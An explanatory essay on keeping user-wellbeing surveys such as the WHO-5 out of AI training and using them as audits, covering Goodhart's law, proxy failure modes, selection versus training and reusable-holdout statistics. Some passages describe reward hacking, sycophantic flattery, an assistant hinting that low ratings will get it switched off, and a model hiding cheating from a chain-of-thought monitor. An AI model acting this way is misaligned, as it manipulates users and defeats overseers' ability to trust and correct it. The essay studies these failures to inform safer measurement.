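# Keeping measures of user wellbeing out of AI training and using them as audits

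## What it means to hold a wellbeing measure out of training

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on signs of user approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. A wellbeing measure is meant to show how a person's life or mental state is going, usually through a questionnaire. The two can differ, because a user can approve of every answer an assistant gives while their life gets worse. A company that collects wellbeing scores can train the assistant to raise them. Holding the measure out means keeping the scores out of training and using them only to check whether an assistant trained by other means is doing its users any good. The reason for doing this is an old worry in economics and social science that a number tends to stop measuring what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target.

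### How companies train an assistant and choose what to release

An assistant begins as a model trained to predict text in a very large body of writing. This stage, pretraining, gives it knowledge but not the manner of an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users, describes the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

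A number used this way is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, each with its own weight. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

Software can check some of this directly, such as the answer to a sum, but not whether a person would like a reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which developers have people compare responses, train a second model to predict their preferences, and then train the assistant against those predictions, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The second model, called a reward model, is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for something that nobody can measure directly. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), its weakness is that it is also a model, so a reply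 can get a high score through flattery or trickery. Production teams rarely run the procedure just once. They keep revising the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models, so what a company learns from one release can shape the next, whether or not anyone planned it.

Training leaves developers with several candidate models, often copies of the same model saved at different points (checkpoints). OpenAI says its candidates went through four kinds of check in 2025. Staff ran them on fixed sets of test questions, and experts spent time talking to them. Safety evaluations followed, some of which could block a release, while others, on matters such as deception, mostly tracked progress. Finally, in an A/B test, a small, randomly chosen share of users got the new version, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between paired answers and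 their usage. None of the checks OpenAI describes measures how users' lives went afterwards.

### Training, validation and test measures

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the first, compare versions on the second, and use the third only after they have finished choosing. Developers can divide measures the same way. They use a training measure to adjust the model's weights. They use a validation measure repeatedly to choose between versions, which is called selection, but never to adjust the weights. They consult a test measure rarely, ideally once, after making all their choices.

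Lambert gives an example of selection in *Lecture 9* of a course on this kind of training. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released the checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores rather than those that did best on chat tests graded by another language model.

Holding back some data is a weaker safeguard than holding back a whole measure. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. In overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task, so fresh data will expose the problem. In over-optimization, the model improves on the proxy even on fresh data, but those gains stop bringing it closer to the goal, so testing the same proxy on fresh data won't expose the problem.

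Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one of the models and scored it with both. A gap between the scores would show that the assistant had learned the quirks of one half. But if the people who supplied the data liked flattery, both models would reward it, and the gap could stay small while the assistant got steadily worse. Detecting that requires a different kind of measure. A wellbeing questionnaire is a candidate because its questions are about the person's life rather than the assistant's answer.

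### What a wellbeing measure looks like

Some wellbeing measures are a single question. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* gives the one at the core of many surveys: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Passing moods don't affect the answers much because the question is about life as a whole.

The WHO-5 is a questionnaire with five statements about the last two weeks. The Danish psychiatrist Per Bech developed it in the 1990s, and the World Health Organization has reissued it as a free form (WHO, 2024). The first statement is "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", and the others concern feeling calm and relaxed, feeling active and vigorous, waking up fresh and rested, and having a daily life full of interesting things. For each, the respondent picks a number from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). The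 five numbers add up to a raw score from 0 to 25, and multiplying it by four gives a percentage score from 0 to 100. A percentage score below 50 is the suggested sign of poor wellbeing and a reason to look further, for instance for depression.

Someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 has a raw score of 13 and a percentage score of 52. Answering one step lower on any item would reduce the percentage score to 48, which is below the cutoff. So the form is coarse for one person on one day, though averages over many people are steadier. A systematic review, *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index*, found the form adequately valid for depression screening and as an outcome measure in clinical trials.

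None of the questions on the wellbeing form are about a product. A respondent's sleep, job and family all affect the score, and an AI assistant probably accounts for a small part of it at most. This makes the form hard to game directly, but it also makes any effect of the assistant hard to detect.

Therapists already use short forms like these during treatment, a practice called routine outcome monitoring or progress feedback. The patient fills in a form at each session and the therapist sees the result. *Feedback versus no feedback in improving patient outcome in group psychotherapy*, a trial protocol, dates the growth of interest in the practice to a set of session-by-session measures published in 1996. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews the more advanced systems, in which software compares the patient's scores with earlier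 patients' progress and alerts the therapist when the patient is doing markedly worse than expected. The therapist then decides whether to change the treatment.

Such an alert could help because clinicians can fail to predict which patients will deteriorate. In one study in the review, they predicted that 3 of 550 patients would deteriorate, and 40 did. The benefit is modest, though. Across 58 studies, feedback improved symptoms by about 0.15 standard deviations.

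The idea of feeding wellbeing answers back to an AI assistant borrows from the practice of showing therapists their patients' weekly forms, but the two are only partly alike. A therapist reads a patient's form alongside everything else they know about that patient, and can decide that a low score reflects a bad week. Reinforcement learning changes the model in whatever direction raises the score, across every conversation, without any such judgment. Therapy research has a milder version of the same problem. In most of the feedback studies, as de Jong and colleagues point out, researchers judged whether feedback had worked by using the same form that therapists saw each week. Some of the improvement may therefore come from patients who had learned to attend to that form or who wanted to please.

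### Goodhart, Campbell and the slogan

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to pick the definition that had shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The usual printed source is Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

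In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart later played the remark down as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The oil shock of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relations anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the series that governments had chosen as targets. Chance might explain part of that, since a series picked for looking steady will often look less steady later. Goodhart offers two further explanations. The first is that people affected by a target change their behaviour to meet it. The second is that the authorities who set the target want to show success, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it. This second explanation applies fairly well to a company that evaluates its own product.

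Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, published a similar law in 1976. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, when officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, some departments recorded complaints only after solving them. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, so the measure distorted sentencing as well as the crime figures.

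Another of Campbell's examples is closer to the idea of an audit. People in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. He rightly called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

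The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. She was writing about examination results, and was condensing Keith Hoskin's statement a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that people have since applied the law so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably has a better claim to having stated the idea first.

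In Strathern's sentence, a measure either is a target or is not, whereas under Campbell's law a measure becomes more corrupted the more it is used. The difference matters here because a company can use a wellbeing survey in several ways, and these differ a good deal in how much pressure they put on the survey.

### Five uses of one survey

Suppose a company updates its assistant and, four weeks later, sends the WHO-5 wellbeing survey to a random sample of users. Random sampling prevents enthusiasts from volunteering, though people can still decline to answer. The survey covers the previous two weeks, all of which fall after the update. If the company also left some randomly chosen users on the old version, it can compare the two groups and avoid mistaking the effects of an exam season or a run of bad news for an effect of the update. The company could use the results in five ways, listed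 from the most pressure on the survey to the least.

1. As a reward signal. Reinforcement learning cannot wait four weeks for each rating, so the company would train a model to predict from a conversation what score the user will later report, and then train the assistant to raise the prediction. Facebook did something similar with its news feed in 2018. It asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful, trained a model to predict "meaningful interactions", and ranked posts partly by the result. According to Partnership on AI, the company never published an evaluation of what this did for wellbeing.

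2. To choose between checkpoints. The company trains on other signals, gives several finished versions to separate groups of users, and keeps the version whose users score highest. The survey never touches the weights, but it does decide which weights survive, and over many rounds those decisions add up.

3. As a launch gate, a rule that a model which fails the check does not go out. The company tries the update on a small group for four weeks and stops it if the average falls below a set line. A gate gives nobody a reason to push the score far above the line. It gives a team whose model has just missed it every reason to adjust and try again.

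4. On a dashboard. No rule attaches to the score, but the people who build the assistant see it go up and down, form opinions about what moved it, and act on them.

5. As a sealed audit. A group outside the model team runs the survey on a fixed schedule, keeps the individual results to itself, and reports seldom.

The order is approximate. A dashboard that managers discuss every week could easily exert more pressure than a gate applied twice a year, and tying a bonus to the dashboard would move it near the top of the list.

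By analogy with training, validation and test data, the survey is a training measure when it is used as a reward signal and a validation measure when it is used to choose between checkpoints. When it is used as a gate or on a dashboard, it becomes more like a validation measure the more often people consult it. Only the sealed audit is close to a test measure. It is the clearest case of a held-out audit metric, which is a measure that a company keeps out of training and day-to-day tuning and uses to check whether the measures it does optimize still track what matters. Even a sealed audit influences development, because it has to change some decisions to be useful, and each time the company acts on one, the people building the next version learn something about what scores well on it.

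The claim to be tested is that a company should judge its assistant by a different measure from the one it trains the assistant to raise. The drawback is that the assistant learns almost nothing from a survey kept as a sealed audit, and in the example that survey is the company's only information about its users' lives as opposed to their clicks. This is one reason some people want companies to train on long-run wellbeing instead. Whether the separation is worth this loss depends on how quickly the survey would lose its meaning under each of the five uses, and on whether a survey that nobody has optimized could detect a harm of realistic size.

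## Theory: why training on a measure weakens it more than selecting with it

Training an assistant to raise its score on a survey of user wellbeing can make the survey a worse measure in ways that using the scores to choose between finished versions rarely does. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimized: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can happen at once. Selection alone can cause the first two. Causal failure requires someone to intervene and change what is being measured, as training does, and adversarial failure requires someone with their own goals.

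### Picking the best of ten

Regressional failure comes from noise. Picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest player available is unlikely to be the best.

Suppose a company has ten finished versions of its assistant and picks the one that scores highest on a wellbeing survey. Each version's score is M = W + E, where W is its true effect on users' wellbeing and E is error. Assume that W and E are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and that the unit is the standard deviation of W. M then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's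 expected score is 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18, above the mean. W and E contribute equally to the spread in scores, so on average each supplies half of that lead. The winner's expected true effect is therefore about 1.09 above the mean, and the other 1.09 is error.

Suppose individual WHO-5 percentage scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of half a point. A survey of 1,600 users per version has a sampling error of half a point, so the error variance equals the true variance, as in the previous example. The winner will seem about 1.1 points better than the average version but will really be about 0.5 points better. With 178 users per version, the error variance is nine times the true variance. The winner will then seem 2.4 points better, but only a tenth of that difference will be real.

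Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the best-looking option should expect this sort of disappointment, and they recommended a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the average. In the example with equal variances, the adjustment halves the lead. A fresh survey of the winner would also give an unbiased estimate, at least for the part of the error that comes from sampling. Choosing by the noisy survey was still worthwhile, gaining 1.09 compared with the 1.54 a perfect survey would have gained.

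*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that seems right. Goodhart described a relationship that collapsed when someone tried to use it for control, whereas here the company's choice doesn't change the relationship between survey and wellbeing.

### When the score and wellbeing come apart

In extremal failure, a collapse of the kind Goodhart had in mind, a proxy can track the goal well across the ordinary range but badly outside it. Suppose a company trains a model to predict users' later survey scores from their conversations, and users who thank the assistant warmly in ordinary conversations tend to be doing better. The model learns to predict higher scores when users are warmer. If the company then trains the assistant to raise the predicted score until nearly every conversation ends in effusive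 thanks, the conversations are no longer in the range the model learned from, and some of those grateful users may have come to depend on the assistant for company.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of this. The predictor may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may actually work differently at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with genuine quality, but strong optimization later pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator.

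Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy without changing the condition it used to indicate. Suppose people who sleep badly use the assistant at night, so night-time use is a fair sign of poor wellbeing. If a company trained the assistant to end conversations after midnight, night-time use would fall, but the users would still be awake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)* gives an example from ordinary training. If informative answers also tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the assistant will produce longer answers that are no better.

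In the adversarial kind, an agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. A product team whose bonuses depend on the survey might send it on Saturday mornings, or drop from the sample anyone who has recently complained. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for the version that an incentive produces, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. The assistant could also manipulate the measure, for example by hinting to users that low ratings will get it switched off. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because the models of 2022 were not capable enough for such strategies, but it is no longer safe to assume that about models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using proxies in training, cites an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning (its chain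 of thought, or CoT) for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in that reasoning.

### Why training reaches the empty points first

The best-of-ten calculation assumed that the survey's errors were random. Adding a third part gives M = W + E + H, where H is anything that raises the score without helping anyone. An assistant might raise H by telling users how well they have been coping, so that they rate the past two weeks as better than they felt at the time.

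Selection can only pick up differences that already exist between versions. If the company trained its ten versions on other signals and nothing pushed H up or down, they will differ little in H. Suppose the standard deviation of H across versions is a tenth of that of W. The version with the highest score then has an expected W of about 1.09, as before, and an expected H of about 0.01.

Training can go beyond the differences among existing versions. Suppose a small change to one set of weights raises H ten times as much as an equal change to another set raises W. A basic gradient method, the standard way of adjusting weights, changes each set in proportion to how steeply the score responds to it. The resulting gain is the size of the change times the steepness, so ten times the steepness gives a hundred times the gain. H can gain this much more than W even though the existing versions hardly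 vary in H, as long as H is easy to raise by changing the weights.

This protection for selection can fail when the versions already differ in something that affects survey answers. If the company made its ten versions by giving thumbs-up clicks ten different weights in training, the versions will differ a good deal in how much they flatter users. If flattered users also answer the survey more favourably, choosing by the survey will favour the more flattering versions, even though none of them was trained on the survey.

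*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* gives an example that shows how much the outcome depends on the amount of pressure. A model can give three replies to a prompt. A good reply and a mediocre one each come up 49% of the time, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third, a trick reply, comes up 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but it has a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards. The three replies receive rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the trick reply narrowly scores highest. In the example's formula, training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The factor grows faster with reward when the company relaxes the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table compares training at two penalty settings (0.1 and 0.002) with drawing several replies and keeping the one with the highest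 reward.

| Use of the reward | Chance of the trick reply | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| Keep the best of 4 replies | 8% | 0.84 |
| Keep the best of 10 replies | 18% | 0.81 |
| Keep the best of 100 replies | 87% | 0.47 |
| Light training (penalty 0.1) | 4% | 0.82 |
| Heavy training (penalty 0.002) | over 99% | 0.40 |

Light training does some good here, and choosing among a hundred replies does a lot of harm. So selection is safer largely because companies do less of it. A company might choose among ten finished versions, whereas a training run scores an enormous number of replies and acts on every score. (A later section covers experiments that measured this rise and fall in real models.)

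How badly heavy optimization of a measure turns out depends on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which optimization keeps helping because very large true gains are more common than very large errors.

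Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar result for training with the usual penalty for drift. If extreme errors are rare enough (a light tail), relaxing the penalty keeps producing real improvement. If they are common enough (a heavy tail), a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than before training. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring but may not hold for a model that predicts wellbeing. Questionnaire scores cannot exceed 100, but the assistant would be trained against the predictor's output, which may have no ceiling.

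### Rejecting failures or training to pass

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that choosing models with a test is different in kind from training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes the argument. In the example, a developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce good models and 90% produce bad ones. The developer also has a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad models fail. However, a small change to the weights of any bad model that fails would produce a bad model that passes.

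Suppose the developer leaves the test out of training, tries ideas at random, and throws away every model that fails. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are good, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are bad, and 90 of those pass too. So 50% of the models that pass are good, compared with 10% of all the models. If the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test, training will probably make the small change that lets the bad models pass. The chance that a passing model is good then stays at about 10%. MacDermott presents the 50% as a mathematical result and the 10% as a likely outcome, because nobody can be sure what path training will take.

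MacDermott compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test candidates by having them translate one sentence. The first stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it. The second puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first will probably find a French speaker, but the second will find someone who translated the sentence with an app.

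Rejecting models is expensive. Only 180 of the 1,000 pass, so the developer has to build about 5.6 models for each one it can release. The method's success also depends on how common good models are and how well the test separates them from bad ones. If 1% of models are good, and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes still has only a 2% chance of being good. MacDermott accepts this, and also accepts that real developers don't draw ideas at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which gradually makes the test less reliable (discussed in the next section).

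MacDermott was considering models with dangerous hidden aims, which may well be the usual result of training. The odds are probably better for wellbeing, since most updates to an assistant are unlikely to harm its users' lives. Suppose 90% of updates are harmless, and a wellbeing survey used as a launch gate passes 80% of the harmless updates and 40% of the harmful ones. This test is weak, with the same two-to-one ratio of pass rates as MacDermott's weak case, but it would still cut the share of harmful updates among those released from 10% to about 5%. The company would need only 1.3 candidates per release on average, though the test would also block a fifth of its harmless updates.

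### The case for training on the test anyway

The reply to MacDermott starts from the same rule of probability, written in odds. The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a good model is to pass than a bad one:

odds(good, given a pass) = odds(good) × [chance that a good model passes ÷ chance that a bad model passes]

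In MacDermott's example, the odds start at 1 to 9, the ratio is 9, and the result is even odds. Training on the test usually lowers the ratio, which is the effect MacDermott describes, but it may also raise the share of good models, because what makes a model do well on a decent test is often partly the quality the test is meant to measure. Suppose training on the test raised that share from 10% to 30% and cut the ratio from 9 to 3. The odds would be 3 to 7 times 3, or 9 to 7, and 56% of the passing models would be good. If training raised the share of good models above 50%, it would be worth doing even if it made the test useless.

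So neither rule holds in general. The choice depends on whether training improves the models by a larger factor than it weakens the test. Training can also push the ratio below 1, so that bad models are more likely to pass than good ones. This could happen with a wellbeing survey if an honest assistant sometimes left people feeling worse four weeks later, because it had sent them to a doctor or into a hard conversation with their spouse, and a flattering assistant never did.

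Another objection in the reply is that the tries are not independent. The same people produce all the candidates, using much the same data and methods, so if one is bad for a deep reason, the rest probably are too. Suppose the company's approach is equally likely to produce 20% good models or none. The first model still has a 10% chance of being good. But a company that keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way. If the approach works, 69% of passing models are good, and if it doesn't, none are. The average is 35%, compared with 50% if the tries were independent. Each failure should therefore lower the company's confidence in its approach, and using failures this way is better than simply trying again.

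With MacDermott's numbers, a company that can afford only three candidates has a 55% chance that none passes. If none does, it will be under pressure to release one that failed. A company that can afford only one candidate gets only a warning from the test, and would do better to use whatever it knows about good models in training.

For wellbeing, I think what matters most is how accurately a reward signal could measure the assistant's own effect on a user's life. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reviews experiments in which training against a weak lie detector taught models to evade it, while training against an accurate one made them mostly honest. A predictor of wellbeing would be more like the weak detector.

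Because so little of a person's WHO-5 score depends on the assistant, a model trained to predict scores from conversations will mostly learn to recognize people whose lives are going well. Reinforcement learning compares different replies to the same person, so those circumstances cancel out. The assistant is then trained on the predictor's estimate of which reply does more good, which is the part of its prediction with the least evidence behind it. The assistant can also easily sound as though it improves lives without doing so. Training would therefore probably add little to the share of good models and weaken the test a lot. If a company could show with randomized comparisons that particular kinds of reply improve people's lives months later, it could train on those replies with some confidence.

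Training on a measure also leaves a company knowing less about the result than selecting with it does. A company that trains on its only wellbeing measure may improve its assistant, but it has no good way to find out whether it has.

### Close relatives of the audit measure

Keeping the audit survey out of training is not enough if the company trains on something very similar. Suppose the WHO-5 is the audit, and the company trains the assistant on answers to a pop-up question in the chat, "How have you been feeling lately?" Answers to both depend on how the person is doing, but also on their mood that day, their wish to be agreeable and how they usually fill in forms. If training raises the pop-up score by making people more agreeable, the audit score will also rise and overstate their wellbeing, even though the company never trained on the audit.

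Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same effect using two school tests with correlated scores. A teacher drills the class in general test-taking skills, which helps on both tests. If each score is the sum of knowledge, test-taking skill and luck, all varying equally between pupils, the correlation is two thirds before the drilling. If the drilling brings every pupil to the same level of skill, the correlation drops to a half, because the scores now share only differences in knowledge.

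For an audit, the rise in both scores matters more than the drop in correlation. If the new version of an assistant has in effect coached its users and the old one has not, the difference in scores between the two groups of users will include the effect of the coaching, and auditors will mistake that effect for a difference in wellbeing.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that holding a measure out is a matter of degree. An evaluation measure is more held out the less its errors correlate with those of the training measures. Two questionnaires with different wording may share nearly all their errors, while a questionnaire and a record of whether people kept their jobs or saw their friends would share fewer. Even thumbs-up clicks share some errors with the WHO-5, since a cheerful or obliging person scores high on both.

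### What a reward draws effort away from

Economists reached a related conclusion without assuming that anyone games the measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to give up encouraging curiosity and clear writing to drill the skills on the test. The harm would be the same even if the test measured those skills perfectly.

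Their model of a home contractor is an extreme case of this. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and courtesy, care and good advice, which the owner can't. Both matter, and the job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor neglects the second entirely. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the owner can ask for a sensible mixture. But if the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns most by giving it all their attention, and does so. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

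The result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems (2026)* gives the usual definitions, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when the tasks are complements. If teaching arithmetic well also made it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus for arithmetic would help both.

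*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation (2026)* applies this model to AI, with the developer as employer and the AI system as worker. An assistant doesn't get tired, but each reply has one tone and a limited length, so more reassurance often means less candour. If a company rewarded the assistant for higher predicted WHO-5 scores, it would tend to neglect what the questionnaire's five statements leave out, such as whether users are learning anything or making their own decisions.

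The same reasoning suggests that holding the survey out is not enough. Companies already reward user approval. If approval and wellbeing compete, and wellbeing earns no reward, the model predicts that wellbeing will suffer, and a sealed audit can't prevent that until somebody acts on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Only the second option is available when the employer can't measure the task, and the same is nearly true when the employer can measure it only badly. For an AI company, this would mean responding to a poor audit by giving thumbs-up clicks less weight in training and leaving the wellbeing score out of the reward.

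## Statistics: how many decisions a held-out measure can inform

A company that changes its training after a poor wellbeing audit has to rerun the audit to find out whether the change worked. The more often it does this, the more likely it is that at least one of the results is due to chance.

Suppose the company runs the WHO-5 survey after each of 20 updates, comparing users on the new version with users on the old one. It treats a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Even if none of the updates changed anything, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 comparisons is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which testing enough colours eventually turns up one that correlates with acne.

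A single survey can cause the same problem. The WHO-5 has five statements, and splitting the answers to each by four age groups gives 20 comparisons. The chance of at least one false alarm is somewhat below the 64% expected for independent comparisons, because one person's five answers tend to rise and fall together. The usual remedy is to tighten the threshold from 5% to 0.25%. This lowers the chance of any false alarm in 20 comparisons to about 5%, but a difference has to be about one and a half times as large to count. The remedy works only if the company fixes its list of comparisons before anyone sees the answers.

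### Choosing the next question after seeing the last answer

Adaptive reuse means using the same held-out data again after earlier results from it have shaped the next attempt. In the example of 20 updates, the company surveys new people each time, so the sampling errors in one survey don't carry over to the next. But new surveys take weeks, and a team that can check an idea in minutes against a file linking past conversations to later survey answers will be tempted to keep using that file. A company might also survey the same panel of people each time.

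A team that fixes 20 questions in advance can ask only those 20. But if each question depends on the yes-or-no answers to the earlier ones, the team might have ended up asking any of over a million questions, and some of them will fit the quirks of the particular respondents. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of papers they published in 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe this as an implicit and potentially very large set of comparisons.

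*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on held-out scores. Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about a secret list of 4,000 yes-or-no answers fills in 400 answer sheets at random and learns the score of each. The best sheet will get about 52% right by luck. If the analyst keeps every sheet that scored at least 50% and takes a majority vote of those sheets on each question, the resulting sheet will score about 57%, but it would do no better than chance on new questions.

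Ordinary analysis can go wrong in the same way. Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin toss, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. Their simulated analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the label in the training half, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the held-out half, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50%.

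### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues limit how much the analyst learns about the held-out records. Their methods come from differential privacy, a mathematical standard under which changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result. When results depend so little on any one respondent, an analyst can't use them to learn the quirks of a particular group of respondents.

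The simplest version adds random noise to every answer, while the reusable holdout reveals less. Suppose the company surveys 20,000 users, gives half of the records to its product team, and leaves the other half with a separate audit group.

1. The team analyses its own half however it likes. It finds, say, that 14% of users both chat after midnight and have a WHO-5 score below 50.
2. The audit group's software calculates the same share in the held-out half. It compares the two figures, using a threshold of about four percentage points with a little random noise added.
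3. If the gap is below the threshold, the team learns only that its own figure holds up. This would probably happen if the held-out figure were 13%.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, as it probably would be if the held-out figure were 8%, the team receives the held-out figure with noise added. The software then deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the software stops answering.

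A team therefore uses up the budget mainly when it is wrong. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the coin-toss experiment with this method, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. They used a lower threshold than their proof requires, so the experiment is evidence that the method works in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If an entry beats the team's best score so far by more than a set margin, the organizer publishes the new score after rounding it. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old one. With a best score of 61 and a margin of one point, an entry that scores 61.4 is shown as 61, and an entry that scores 62.3 is shown as 62.

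The method works because a team's score can improve only a limited number of times. On a 100-point scale with a one-point margin, a team can see its score change at most about 100 times, however many entries it submits. Blum and Hardt tried the random-sheet attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The error grew quickly when the organizer published precise scores, as the competition site Kaggle did, and stayed small under the Ladder. They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition. It changed the order of a few of the top ten, but those changes were too small to be statistically significant.

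The table shows how the number of questions the company can safely ask grows with the sample size, for a fixed error.

| Method | What the analyst learns | Growth in safe adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| New respondents for every question | The exact average | In proportion to the total sample |
| Noise on every answer | A slightly wrong average | Roughly with the square of the sample |
| Reusable holdout | Whether a figure holds up, and a noisy correction if not | Exponentially, if the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of the sample |
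| The Ladder | Only clear new records | Exponentially |

A wellbeing audit mainly looks for harm, but the Ladder returns the same result for a version that makes users much worse off as for one that merely fails to beat the best score so far. A launch gate that reports only pass or fail against a fixed threshold would similarly limit the information released and would still catch the harmful version.

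### Fifty versions and one panel

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the Ladder's reply to a single yes or no: did this version beat the best so far? Their version comes with an explicit margin of error for any score on a scale from 0 to 1:

margin = √( ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n )

Here n is the number of respondents, δ is the accepted chance that the margin is wrong, and N is the number of versions the company could have reached by this point, depending on the replies it received.

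Suppose the company recruits a standing panel of 5,000 randomly chosen users. It gives them each candidate version for four weeks and then sends them the WHO-5. The audit group tells the model team only whether the average beat the previous best. Testing 50 candidates would take nearly four years. The company allows for up to seven improvements and accepts a 5% total chance that any of the seven margins is wrong, which it divides equally among them. The first version always counts as an improvement, so N is 1 and the margin is 2.4 points on the 100-point scale. By the seventh improvement, the previous six could be any six of up to 49 earlier candidates, so N is about 14 million and the margin is 4.7 points.

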